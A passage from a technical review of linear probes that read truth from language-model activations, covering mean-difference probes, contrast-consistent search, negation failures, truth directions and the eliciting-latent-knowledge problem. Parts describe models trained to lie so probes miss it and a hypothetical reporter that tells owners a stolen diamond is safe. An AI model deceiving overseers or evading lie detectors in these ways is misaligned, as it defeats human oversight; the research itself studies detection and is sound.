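Marks and Tegmark saw such groups in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. The main direction for city statements in the 13-billion model also separated true from false statements in other datasets. In the 7-billion model, number statements were grouped by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated along the same line but in opposite directions, so a probe fitted to one kind would reverse true and false for the other. In the 70-billion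 model, both kinds separated in the same direction. Marks and Tegmark concluded that larger models represent more abstract properties, possibly including truth.

### Fitting a probe

The simplest probe uses the average activation of the true statements, $\mu^+$, and the average of the false ones, $\mu^-$. The vector from one to the other is the mean-difference direction:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

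To classify a new activation $x$, the probe computes

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^T x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Marks and Tegmark first subtract the dataset's average from every activation, so positive scores mean "true" and negative scores mean "false".

Suppose activations had only two entries, and four true and four false statements gave the values in the table below. The true statements average $(1, 0)$ and the false ones $(-1, 0)$, so $\theta = (2, 0)$. The probe therefore uses only the first entry, and it classifies six of the eight statements correctly.

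| Label | Activation | Mean difference | Corrected for covariance | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (3, 2) | 6 | 5.25 | 9 |
| True | (−1, −2) | −2 | 3.25 | 1 |
| True | (1.5, −0.5) | 3 | 8.25 | 9 |
| True | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| False | (1, 2) | 2 | −3.25 | −1 |
| False | (−3, −2) | −6 | −5.25 | −9 |
| False | (−0.5, −0.5) | −1 | −0.25 | −1 |
| False | (−1.5, 0.5) | −3 | −8.25 | −9 |

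The two errors come from a feature that has nothing to do with truth. It might be how famous the city is. This feature raises or lowers both entries together, and in two statements it shifts the first entry enough to hide the effect of truth. The second entry shows how large the shift was, so a better probe can subtract it. The corrected version does this with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the entries vary, separately and together, around the average of their own class:

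$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^T \Sigma^{-1} x)$$

In the example,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2.125 & 1.875 \\ 1.875 & 2.125 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\theta = \begin{pmatrix} 4.25 \\ -3.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

With these weights, the probe classifies all eight statements correctly. Marks and Tegmark use the correction only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements. In another dataset, fame might affect the activations differently or not vary at all, and the correction would then subtract the wrong amount. They therefore test transfer to other datasets using $\theta$ without the correction.

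Logistic regression, the most common way to train a linear probe, adjusts the weights until the predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. If a straight line can separate the two classes, the weights tend towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between them. Here that direction is $(5, -3)$, which is 31 degrees away from $\theta$. It also classifies every statement correctly, but it is not the direction in which true and false statements differ on average. Moving the average false statement along $(5, -3)$ also changes its second entry, so it never reaches the average true statement. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression and the corrected probe find the same direction if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance and the data are unlimited.

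A direction can therefore classify statements well without being the one along which the model represents truth. In this example, only the least accurate of the three probes finds the truth direction.

### Training on one topic and testing on another

A probe trained on statements about cities may classify them correctly only because it has learned something about cities. Marks and Tegmark so trained each probe on one or two datasets and tested it on all the others. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified more than 95 per cent of the Spanish translation statements correctly. The two kinds of statement have almost nothing in common except that they can be true or false, so this is strong evidence for a shared signal.

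Probes transferred better in the larger models than in the 7-billion-parameter one. They also transferred better when the training data paired statements with their opposites, such as "larger than" with "smaller than". A feature such as the close association between "Paris" and "France" correlates with truth in plain statements but with falsehood in negated ones, so a probe trained on both cannot rely on it. However, in the 70-billion-parameter model, the mean-difference probe performed poorly after training on city statements and their negations, which Marks and Tegmark could not explain.

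The researchers also had to check that the probes were not just detecting probable text, since true statements are often more predictable. For the 70-billion-parameter model, truth and log probability correlated at 0.85 for the city statements and 0.95 for the Spanish ones. For negated statements, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country. A probe that detected probability would therefore misclassify most negated statements. But after training on city statements and their negations, probes became better at classifying negated Spanish statements.

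As a second check, the researchers trained probes on 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on the Spanish statements, but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones.

Marks and Tegmark also asked the models to label statements after a few worked examples, and this was a surprisingly weak baseline even with the best prompts they found. That result fits poorly with the explanation proposed by Hase and colleagues, because if a few examples made a model answer from its truth signal, its answers should be about as accurate as a probe of that signal. The comparison is uneven because the probes learned from hundreds or thousands of labelled statements, but it still shows that a model can have a readable truth signal and use it poorly after a few examples.

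### Earlier probes, with and without labels

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used statements on six topics, including animals, companies and chemical elements. They trained a probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. The probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it could learn more complicated boundaries than a straight line. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they repeated this at five depths, from the middle layer to the last, in two models of about 7 billion parameters. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the method for a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and it correctly classified 69 to 88 per cent of the statements on each topic.

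Such probes need labels, which people can't always supply. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, developed a method that does without them, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It uses the fact that a yes-no question cannot have both answers. For each question, the researchers write one text that answers "Yes" ($x^+$) and one that answers "No" ($x^-$), and record the activations for both. They subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply tell the two words apart. They then train a linear probe $p$ to minimise

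$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving every text 0.5, so the second term is small only when at least one of the probabilities is near 0. If a probe gives the two answers 0.9 and 0.2, its loss is $0.1^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.05$. If it gives 0.5 to both, its loss is 0.25. The formula doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so the researchers scored both possibilities and kept the better one.

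Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers. Logistic regression trained on labels reached 83.7 per cent. A CCS probe trained on one task often worked about as well on a different one, and sometimes a single pair of answers was enough to train it. Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is a salient feature, meaning it stands out in the activations. If so, ten labelled examples might easily be enough for a model to settle on it.

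However, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes only the most obvious difference between the texts, and the next most obvious one may not be what the model knows. CCS was also much less accurate in GPT-J, at about 62 per cent, than in the other five models, and GPT-J was the only one of the six with the design of today's chatbots.

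### Why probes failed on the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested both methods on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes like Azaria and Mitchell's had classified about 82 per cent of scientific facts correctly, but their accuracy on negated facts was between 37 and 41 per cent, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and negated statements about companies to the training data raised this to between 53 and 60 per cent. The CCS probes satisfied the loss function almost perfectly, but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time. They had learned to detect the word "not". At the last layer, they gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04.

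Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that more training data would not fully solve the problem. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and these tend to be uncontroversial, easy to verify and present in textbooks. On such statements, a probe that detects "true and commonly believed" would score as well as one that detects truth. CCS needs no labels, but it too can pick out the wrong property, because properties other than truth can satisfy its consistency test.

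Marks and Tegmark's results partly answered the objection about negation, because training on negated statements helped in their larger models. This still left open whether there was one general truth direction or a separate one for each kind of sentence. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that there are two directions, which combine differently in affirmative and negated statements. They describe the activation of statement $j$ in dataset $i$ as approximately

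$$\hat{a}_{ij} = \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\, t_G + \tau_{ij}\, p_i\, t_P$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the dataset's average activation, $\tau_{ij}$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p_i$ is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction $t_G$ always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

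This model explains the failures. Among affirmative statements, true and false differ along $t_G + t_P$, so a probe trained only on them will find that direction. Among negated statements, they differ along $t_G - t_P$. How well the first direction works on the second kind of statement depends on

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2$$

If $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, the probe also works on negated statements. If the two vectors are equally long, its accuracy on those statements is no better than chance, and if $t_P$ is longer, it misclassifies most of them.

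All three cases occur in a single model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. Marks and Tegmark saw the same sequence in their plots of the 13-billion-parameter model. In the early layers, true and false statements about cities separated in opposite directions depending on whether the statements were plain or negated. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and finally they were the same. Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12 of a closely related model, so their pair of equally important directions seems to be a stage in processing.

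The late layers may be unsuitable too. Vicidomini tested fourteen models and found that truth was easiest to read from layers roughly one third to two thirds of the way through. Levinstein and Herrmann had used only the last layer and two others close to it, which may partly explain why their probes did poorly even after training on negated statements.

Probes that Bürger and colleagues trained on both kinds of sentence worked well on topics left out of training. Logistic regression was right 94.6 per cent of the time, the mean-difference probe 92.2 per cent and CCS 84.8 per cent. The general direction also worked for German translations and for statements joined by "and" or "or". The researchers found the same two directions in the base version of LLaMA3-8B, which matters because the hypothesis requires the signal to come from pretraining.

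They also found signs that each topic has its own truth signal. After they removed both directions from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it did not work on other topics. A model can therefore have both a general truth signal and topic-specific ones.

### How many directions there are

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) gave the first hint that truth might occupy more than one direction. After finding the best direction, it trained a second probe at right angles to the first, and that probe still did better than chance. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted the useful directions in eleven models. They used correct and incorrect answers to questions, which are closer than simple statements to what Hase and colleagues studied. Probes worked best with two to eight dimensions and became less accurate with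 more. Within those dimensions, checking whether an activation was closer to the average for correct or incorrect answers was about as accurate as using a trained probe.

Such simple probes need few labels. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, Cho and colleagues measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe 1.0. Their probe reached 0.60 with five labelled examples, 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100. In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), a mean-difference probe needed only 50 labelled examples to come within 2.1 percentage points of logistic regression in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the probe beat the models' own answers by at least 38 points. The models' activations thus contained much more information about which answers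 were correct than their answers showed. However, the researchers had to find a new direction for each task, which should be unnecessary if the hypothesis is right.

Vicidomini tested how much a single direction misses by comparing it with a full linear probe. The sentences came in pairs that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The single direction was the one along which paired activations differed most. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on 45 pairs of well-known facts, compared with 0.99 for the full probe. On 250 more obscure pairs, the figures were 0.79 and 0.85. When the pairs came from two different sources, the single direction fell to 0.64 while the full probe stayed at 0.84. Truth could still be decoded from the mixed data, but much of that information did not lie along one shared direction.

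Vicidomini also reports that, within each model family, the single direction misses less when the model knows more of the facts. The figures support this only in part. The gap shrinks from the smaller Llama-3.2 model to the larger one, but grows slightly between two Granite models and between the two smallest Qwen models. The single direction becomes more accurate from smaller to larger models in all three families, as one would expect if the larger models know more of the facts.

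Gemma-2-2b is the exception most relevant to elicitation. Its instruction-tuned version completed 34 per cent of facts correctly, compared with 36 per cent for the base version. Yet the AUROC of the single direction rose from 0.78 to 0.88, while that of the full probe hardly changed. Instruction tuning seems to have concentrated existing information along one direction. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the single direction's AUROC rose only from 0.83 to 0.84.

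The effect of negation is also clear in recent models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini's direction for affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.98 on affirmative statements but 0.08 on negated ones, where the general direction reached 0.95. When both kinds of statement were mixed without labels, the largest difference among them was almost exactly along the polarity-sensitive direction, so an unsupervised method that follows the largest difference would miss the general direction. In the larger Qwen3-32B, *Social Priors* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.0 for the general direction on both kinds of statement, and fine-tuning did not make the probe less accurate.

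### Whose truth, and whether the model uses it

A probe can be highly accurate on simple facts whether it detects the model's own view of them or the view of a character the model is playing. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes on three models answering as characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when they had to compare correct and incorrect answers from the same character. This could happen if the probes detect what the current speaker would accept as true. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) trained thirteen models to say the opposite of what they believed. Probes that could detect lies when a prompt had told the model to lie did much worse on these models.

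Even if a probe detects truth, the model may not use that information. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster can predict prices accurately by reversing everything the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't use this information and keeps buying the wrong shares. Similarly, a probe can find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use, because the probe's training rewards only accurate predictions.

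Levinstein and Herrmann, following the philosopher Harding, set three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents truth. The pattern must contain information about truth, the model must use the pattern in its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. Probing tests only the first condition. To test the second, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's answers change. Marks and Tegmark did this and found that probes that had classified the Spanish statements about equally well differed greatly in how much their directions changed the answers.

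## Theoretical reasons why a few examples could be enough

In theory, ten examples can be enough to pick out a direction that already separates true from false, though Marks and Tegmark's probes were trained on far more. The reasoning is easiest to follow for the simplest of Hase's training methods, a linear probe on the frozen model's activations.

### The first step of training

Suppose a probe has to classify $n$ statements. Let $z_i$ be the activation for statement $i$, and let $y_i$ be +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The usual loss for this task, the logistic loss, and its gradient are

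$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i w^T z_i}\right), \qquad \nabla L(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(-y_i w^T z_i)\,y_i z_i$$

The factor $\sigma(-y_i w^T z_i)$ controls how much each example counts. It is close to 0 for a statement that the probe already classifies correctly by a wide margin, and close to 1 for one it gets badly wrong. If all the weights start at zero, every score is 0 and every factor is ½. If half the statements are true, a first step of size $\eta$ then gives

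$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i z_i = \frac{\eta}{4}\,(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

So the first step points exactly along the mean-difference direction. In the earlier example with eight statements, a step of size 1 gives the weights $(0.5, 0)$, and further training turns them towards $(5, -3)$.

Hase and colleagues trained their probe to compare the answer options within a question, which leads to almost the same result. With $m$ options, the probe starts by giving each a probability of $1/m$, and the first step is

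$$w_1 = \eta\,\frac{m-1}{m}\,(\mu_{\text{correct}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}})$$

This version doesn't need balanced labels, because every question has both correct and wrong options. Anything that adds the same amount to all of a question's activations, as its topic might, cancels out.

Hase's team trained each probe for far more than one step, making 100 passes through the data with a penalty on large weights. If the penalty keeps every score near zero, the examples still count about equally throughout training, and the final weights stay close to the mean-difference direction. Whether the penalty did this depends on the scale of the activations. Each probe's input had 16,384 entries because the team joined the activations from a middle layer and the last layer. The penalty allowed them to train the probe stably on as few as ten questions.

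### How many examples it takes

With ten examples, the probe has only a rough estimate of the mean difference. Suppose the true and false averages are a distance $\delta$ apart, and individual activations scatter around them with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $k$ directions. With $n/2$ examples of each kind, the error in the estimated difference has a variance of $4\sigma^2/n$ in each direction. The estimate therefore has a length of about $\sqrt{\delta^2 + 4k\sigma^2/n}$, of which only $\delta$ is signal. A new true statement scores on average $\delta^2/2$ above the midpoint between the classes, and its score varies by $\sigma$ times the length of the estimate. Ignoring any error in the midpoint, the probe's accuracy is about

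$$\Phi\left(\frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma\sqrt{\delta^2 + 4k\sigma^2/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Separation $\delta$ | Directions $k$ | 10 examples | 40 examples | 160 examples | Unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4\sigma$ | 10 | 96% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| $4\sigma$ | 100 | 86% | 94% | 97% | 98% |
| $4\sigma$ | 8,192 | 56% | 61% | 70% | 98% |
| $2\sigma$ | 100 | 62% | 70% | 78% | 84% |

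When $\delta = 4\sigma$ and $k = 100$, ten examples give an accuracy of 86 per cent, although the estimated direction is about 58 degrees away from the true one. The estimate still works because its errors are spread over a hundred directions and mostly cancel out when it is applied to a new statement. With 160 examples, the angle shrinks to about 22 degrees and accuracy rises to 97 per cent. But if the noise were spread equally over all 8,192 entries of a Llama-2-70b activation, a direction estimated from ten examples would classify statements barely better than guessing. The argument therefore holds only if truth is one of the main ways in which activations differ.

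These figures are illustrative, and $4\sigma$ and 100 are just convenient round numbers. Hase's actual probe did much worse. After 160 examples, its accuracy on MMLU was 53.0 per cent, less than five points above the model's score with no examples. The calculation also doesn't apply directly to prompting, which involves no gradient steps, or to QLoRA, which changes the activations themselves.

The formula assumes normally distributed noise that is equally strong in every direction and the same for true and false statements. It also assumes that the correct and wrong examples differ systematically only in truth. If correct examples also tend to be longer, the mean difference will include length, and more examples of the same kind won't remove that effect.

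Its most important assumption is that easy and hard questions share the same direction. Suppose they do, but the two classes are only $2\sigma$ apart on hard questions, perhaps because the model is less confident in the answers. Ten easy examples would then give 70 per cent accuracy on hard questions, and ten hard examples only 62 per cent, because the direction is easier to find when the classes are further apart. Suppose instead that the separation is always $4\sigma$, but the hard direction is 60 degrees away from the easy one. Ten easy examples would again give 70 per cent accuracy on hard questions, but ten hard examples would give 86 per cent.

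Hase's finding that easy examples work about as well as hard ones fits a shared direction, but it also fits two moderately different directions. If the directions were 30 degrees apart, ten easy examples would still give 82 per cent accuracy, about 90 per cent of the improvement over guessing that hard examples give. Most of Hase's estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference of this size.

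### When true and expected answers agree

The examples might also select something other than truth. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes this problem using an imagined AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The owners want to know whether the diamond is really there, but a thief could fool the camera. So the owners train another part, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state. They train it only on scenes that people can label with confidence, and hope that it will also answer honestly about scenes that people can't follow.

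Two different kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's information about the diamond into words. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person who saw them would conclude. In easy scenes that person would be right, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

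We can see the same ambiguity in a linear probe. Suppose that truth and common belief lie along separate directions, $t$ and $h$, which have length 1 and are at right angles. They separate the activations by $a$ and $b$. On easy questions the true answer is also the one people would give, so the mean difference contains both:

$$\mu^+ - \mu^- = a\,t + b\,h$$

A true statement that most people disbelieve lies on the true side of one direction and the false side of the other. Its score is

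$$(a\,t + b\,h)\cdot\left(\tfrac{a}{2}\,t - \tfrac{b}{2}\,h\right) = \frac{a^2 - b^2}{2}$$

The probe classifies it as true only if $a$ is greater than $b$. More easy examples would help the probe estimate the same mixture more precisely, but they would not change the balance between $a$ and $b$. Pretraining on human-written text could easily make common belief the stronger of the two. Something like this may have happened when Clymer and colleagues' model came to prefer popular misconceptions.

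Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator over the direct translator, because only the simulator reproduces them. Harder questions with reliable labels would help only up to a point. Christiano and colleagues consider having someone tamper with the vault and then label the scene, since that person would know things an observer would miss. This would rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an extremely careful observer. Similarly, questions about misconceptions can rule out a simulation of the average person but not of a well-informed one.

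Christiano and colleagues therefore also looked for ways to reward the direct translator for how it works. The direct translator seems simpler, because it only has to locate a few concepts, while the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. But that model does not grow as the predictor becomes more advanced, while translation may get harder. If the predictor represented the world as atoms, even counting the people in a room would take an elaborate translation. The direct translator also seems faster, because it can reuse what the predictor has already computed, unless the training scenes are so easy that simulating a person is quick too.

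Another idea was to penalise reporters for using information that the predictor computes late, such as the finished video. This would fail if the predictor computed what people would believe before it computed what was true. For example, a thief might hack the camera first and take the diamond only if nobody could find out. The reporter could then save time by answering "safe" as soon as the predictor had computed that people would believe it.

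The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* describes one that would penalise a reporter for changing its answer abruptly when the predictor's state has barely changed. Suppose a thief raises a fake screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt. Once the screen is fast enough to go up between two frames, the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe", though the theft has barely changed. ARC objected that a predictor might store its beliefs in something like sentences, where a small change such as inserting "not" reverses the meaning. The direct translator would then have to change its answers abruptly too.

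These objections show that a method could fail, not that it usually will. ARC was looking for a method that works in every case it could imagine, and Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter. In a language model, a reporter that reads the answer from a single truth direction would be about as simple and fast as possible. But if pretraining has also produced a direction for common belief, a reporter that reads that direction would be just as simple and fast, because the model would already have simulated people, so neither simplicity nor speed would be a reason to expect one reporter over the other.

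### Why a model might learn to track truth

Pretraining doesn't directly reward truth, so it isn't obvious why a model would learn to represent it. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that this happens because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. If a writer has called the moon landing a hoax, a model that represents that claim as false can better predict that the writer will go on to call the Earth flat.

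They found some evidence for this in 2,913 news articles with labels for whether each event happened. Only 2 per cent of events were labelled "certainly false", but two events from the same article both had that label about twice as often as expected by chance. This evidence is weak because an accurate article can report that several things did not happen.

To see whether such a pattern is enough to produce a truth direction, they trained small models on sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and another attribute. One sequence might contain "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality" and "British". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the correct attributes can use the first pair to judge whether to expect a correct answer in the second. If there are many possible attributes,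 this reduces its loss on the last token by

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

This is one bit when half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are.

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a model with a single layer could detect truth. When it processes a subject, it retrieves the memorised attribute and subtracts the subject. When it processes an attribute, it retrieves the matching subject and subtracts the attribute. These four parts cancel if the subject and attribute belong together, but otherwise all four remain, so the model's activation vectors are longer after a false statement.

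Transformers normalise their activations, which means rescaling them to a standard length, and this can turn a difference in length into a truth direction. Suppose the four parts have equal strength, and the activation also contains two fixed parts of length 1, one of which marks the position in the sequence. When the simplified model averages over two tokens, the activation has length $\sqrt{2}$ after a true statement and $\sqrt{3}$ after a false one. Dividing by the length leaves the position marker at 0.71 for true statements and 0.58 for false ones, so a linear probe can separate them perfectly using this entry alone. The rescaling also makes the model more confident in its memorised answer after a true statement. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that without normalisation, no linear probe could separate true from false at this point in their model.

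In a version where training could adjust every part of the model and 99 per cent of sequences were true, the model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches. It then gave the memorised answer with near certainty, even after a false statement. The truth direction appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches, after about a million examples, and the model became less confident after false statements at roughly the same time. The direction appeared later when 99.9 per cent of sequences were true, and did not appear when all of them were.

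Larger models show a similar but less clear pattern. Ravfogel's team tested whether a probe could tell if the preceding statements were true or false, using versions of Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in pretraining. After 3,000 steps, the model completed 24 per cent of facts correctly and the probe's AUROC was 0.59. By the end of training, these figures had risen to 88 per cent and 0.83. The truth signal grew gradually while the model was still learning facts, and the researchers found no evidence that normalisation created it. They present their mechanism as one possible route to a truth direction, not as an account of how real models work.

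Their theory suggests why examples in a prompt could help without changing the weights. Ten correctly answered questions are ten true statements in a row, so the model should predict another. In Llama-3-8B, the correct ending to a sentence was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. When the researchers added the mean-difference vector to the model's activations, correct answers tended to become more likely, even after false sentences.

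Evidence that a text is truthful could build up quickly. Suppose a model starts with a 1 per cent probability that a text's answers are all correct and a 99 per cent probability that they are random picks from four options. Each correct answer is four times as likely if the text is truthful, so the probability that it is truthful rises to 91 per cent after five correct answers and 99.99 per cent after ten. But if the alternative is someone who gets easy questions right and repeats popular mistakes on hard ones, ten correct answers to easy questions are no evidence either way.

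The theory also implies two limits on what the examples can draw out. The model detects truth by comparing a statement with what it has memorised, so it would have no signal for facts it never learned. And in the toy model, a "true" attribute is the one that most often follows its subject in the training data. If real models learn truth in the same way, they would represent a misconception as true when it is more common in the data than the correct answer. The researchers also did not test whether a truth direction learned from one kind of fact works for another. When they trained small models on ordinary sentences, they used only one kind of fact for each model, such as where people work.

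### Learning to recognise truthful writers

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* gives a closely related account, in which a model learns to represent a truthful kind of writer. Writing style could be part of what such writers have in common, whereas Ravfogel's model has no stylistic clues and has to rely on the facts.

One prediction is that before a model writes anything, its activations should show signs of whether it will answer truthfully. Researchers tested this by training probes to predict the truthfulness of Alpaca's answers from its activations at the end of each TruthfulQA question. The probe on the best layer reached an F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, of about 65 per cent, better than guessing but far from reliable. Since the model had not yet produced an answer, the probe was probably detecting the question's style or a false assumption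 in it.

Their fine-tuning results show why the choice of examples matters. Training on truthful answers to TruthfulQA questions raised the share of truthful answers to other questions from 39 to 74 per cent, according to an automated judge. Training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10 per cent, and training on the same number of correctly answered ordinary trivia questions lowered it to 24 per cent. If any correct answers led a model to rely on truth, the trivia should have helped. The researchers' explanation is that ordinary trivia has no popular wrong answers, so answering it correctly doesn't mark someone as especially truthful. Training on trivia may also have changed how the model replied. Putting ten TruthfulQA examples in a prompt, without fine-tuning, did not produce a substantial improvement, but 20 did.

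To test whether the writers in the training data matter, the researchers trained small transformers on arithmetic from invented writers. Each operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. In one dataset, some writers were mostly right about every operator and others mostly wrong. In another, each writer was right about some operators and wrong about others. The researchers then showed each model how new writers used three operators and tested it on a fourth.

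When the data contained a consistently truthful group, the model predicted that a truthful new writer would use the fourth operator correctly. Without such a group, it had no consistent basis for a prediction. It even predicted that the most truthful new writer would get the operator wrong, because the most similar writer in its training data had done so. The training data included correct uses of every operator in both cases, so correct examples alone were not enough for the model to learn a general distinction between true and false.

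In the model with a truthful group, probes could read both the true and the false answer from the activations, whichever kind of writer the model was imitating. The model seems to have computed both answers and then output the one that matched the writer. If large language models do the same, fine-tuning would only have to change which answer the model outputs, and a few examples might be enough. However, each invented writer in that experiment had an explicit name tag, and both answers were equally easy to compute. On a hard physics question, the common mistake may be much easier to compute than the truth, and a model can't output the true answer by selecting it if it can't work it out.

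## How far truth directions carry across topics, tasks and difficulty

Ten easy questions can improve answers to hard ones in the way Hase and colleagues suggest only if the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones stays roughly the same as questions get harder. It can move a little, since a direction 30 degrees off still gave about 90 per cent of the improvement in the earlier calculation. Since 2023, several teams have measured how far it moves by training a probe on one kind of material and testing it on another. Their conclusions range from a "universal truthfulness hyperplane" to "irreconcilable" geometries of truth.

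Some of this disagreement is about what the probes measured. Marks and Tegmark gave their models statements written by someone else and looked for a signal of truth in the activations. Other teams had the model answer questions and used its activations to predict whether its own answers were wrong. A probe can predict these errors without detecting truth. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on an instruction-tuned Mistral model answering trivia questions from TriviaQA. At the last token of the question, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.76 whether the answer would be right. The model had not yet written an answer that could be true or false, so the probe was presumably detecting whether the model was likely to know the answer. That signal could easily differ between trivia and algebra even if the model represents the truth of statements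 in the same way in both.

### Transfer between topics

The clearest case of a shared direction is still Marks and Tegmark's probe, which was trained on number comparisons and then classified Spanish translations. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) checked whether the wording of the statements could explain this, using classifiers that saw only short runs of letters and words from each statement and no language model. Tested on the same number datasets they had trained on, these classifiers were right 97 to 99 per cent of the time, so a probe's high score there shows very little about the model. On the Spanish translations, however, a text classifier trained on numbers was right 49 per cent of the time, while the published probes reached 97 per cent. With training on city statements and their negations and testing on negated translations, the text classifier was right 50 per cent of the time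 and the probes 96 to 99 per cent.

Garg's classifiers had no information linking "gato" to "cat", so the comparison rules out wording as an explanation, but not a language model's word associations. The negated translations test for those associations better, as in Marks and Tegmark's own tests.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that, in Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and". They worked less well on statements joined by "or" in three topics: animals, chemical elements and Spanish translations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that transfer to exam and trivia questions was weaker still, and notes that these questions differ from simple statements in several ways at once. They cover more subjects, some are ambiguous, and some take more work to answer.

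### From easy questions to hard ones

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the effect of difficulty directly. They fine-tuned eight base models separately on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for instance, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

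The team then ranked the questions in each set by difficulty, using measures such as the size of the smaller number in a sum or the population of a city. They trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. To succeed, a probe had to keep tracking the truth while the questions got harder and the model's own answers became unreliable. They scored it by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

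$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor was 0.53, from a probe that had learned to predict Bob's answers. The ceiling was 0.87, from a probe that had learned the correct answers to Alice's hard questions. The best method reached 0.79, which closed 75 per cent of the gap between them. It recovered 89 per cent when the training questions were of all levels of difficulty, so restricting the training to easy questions lowered performance moderately.

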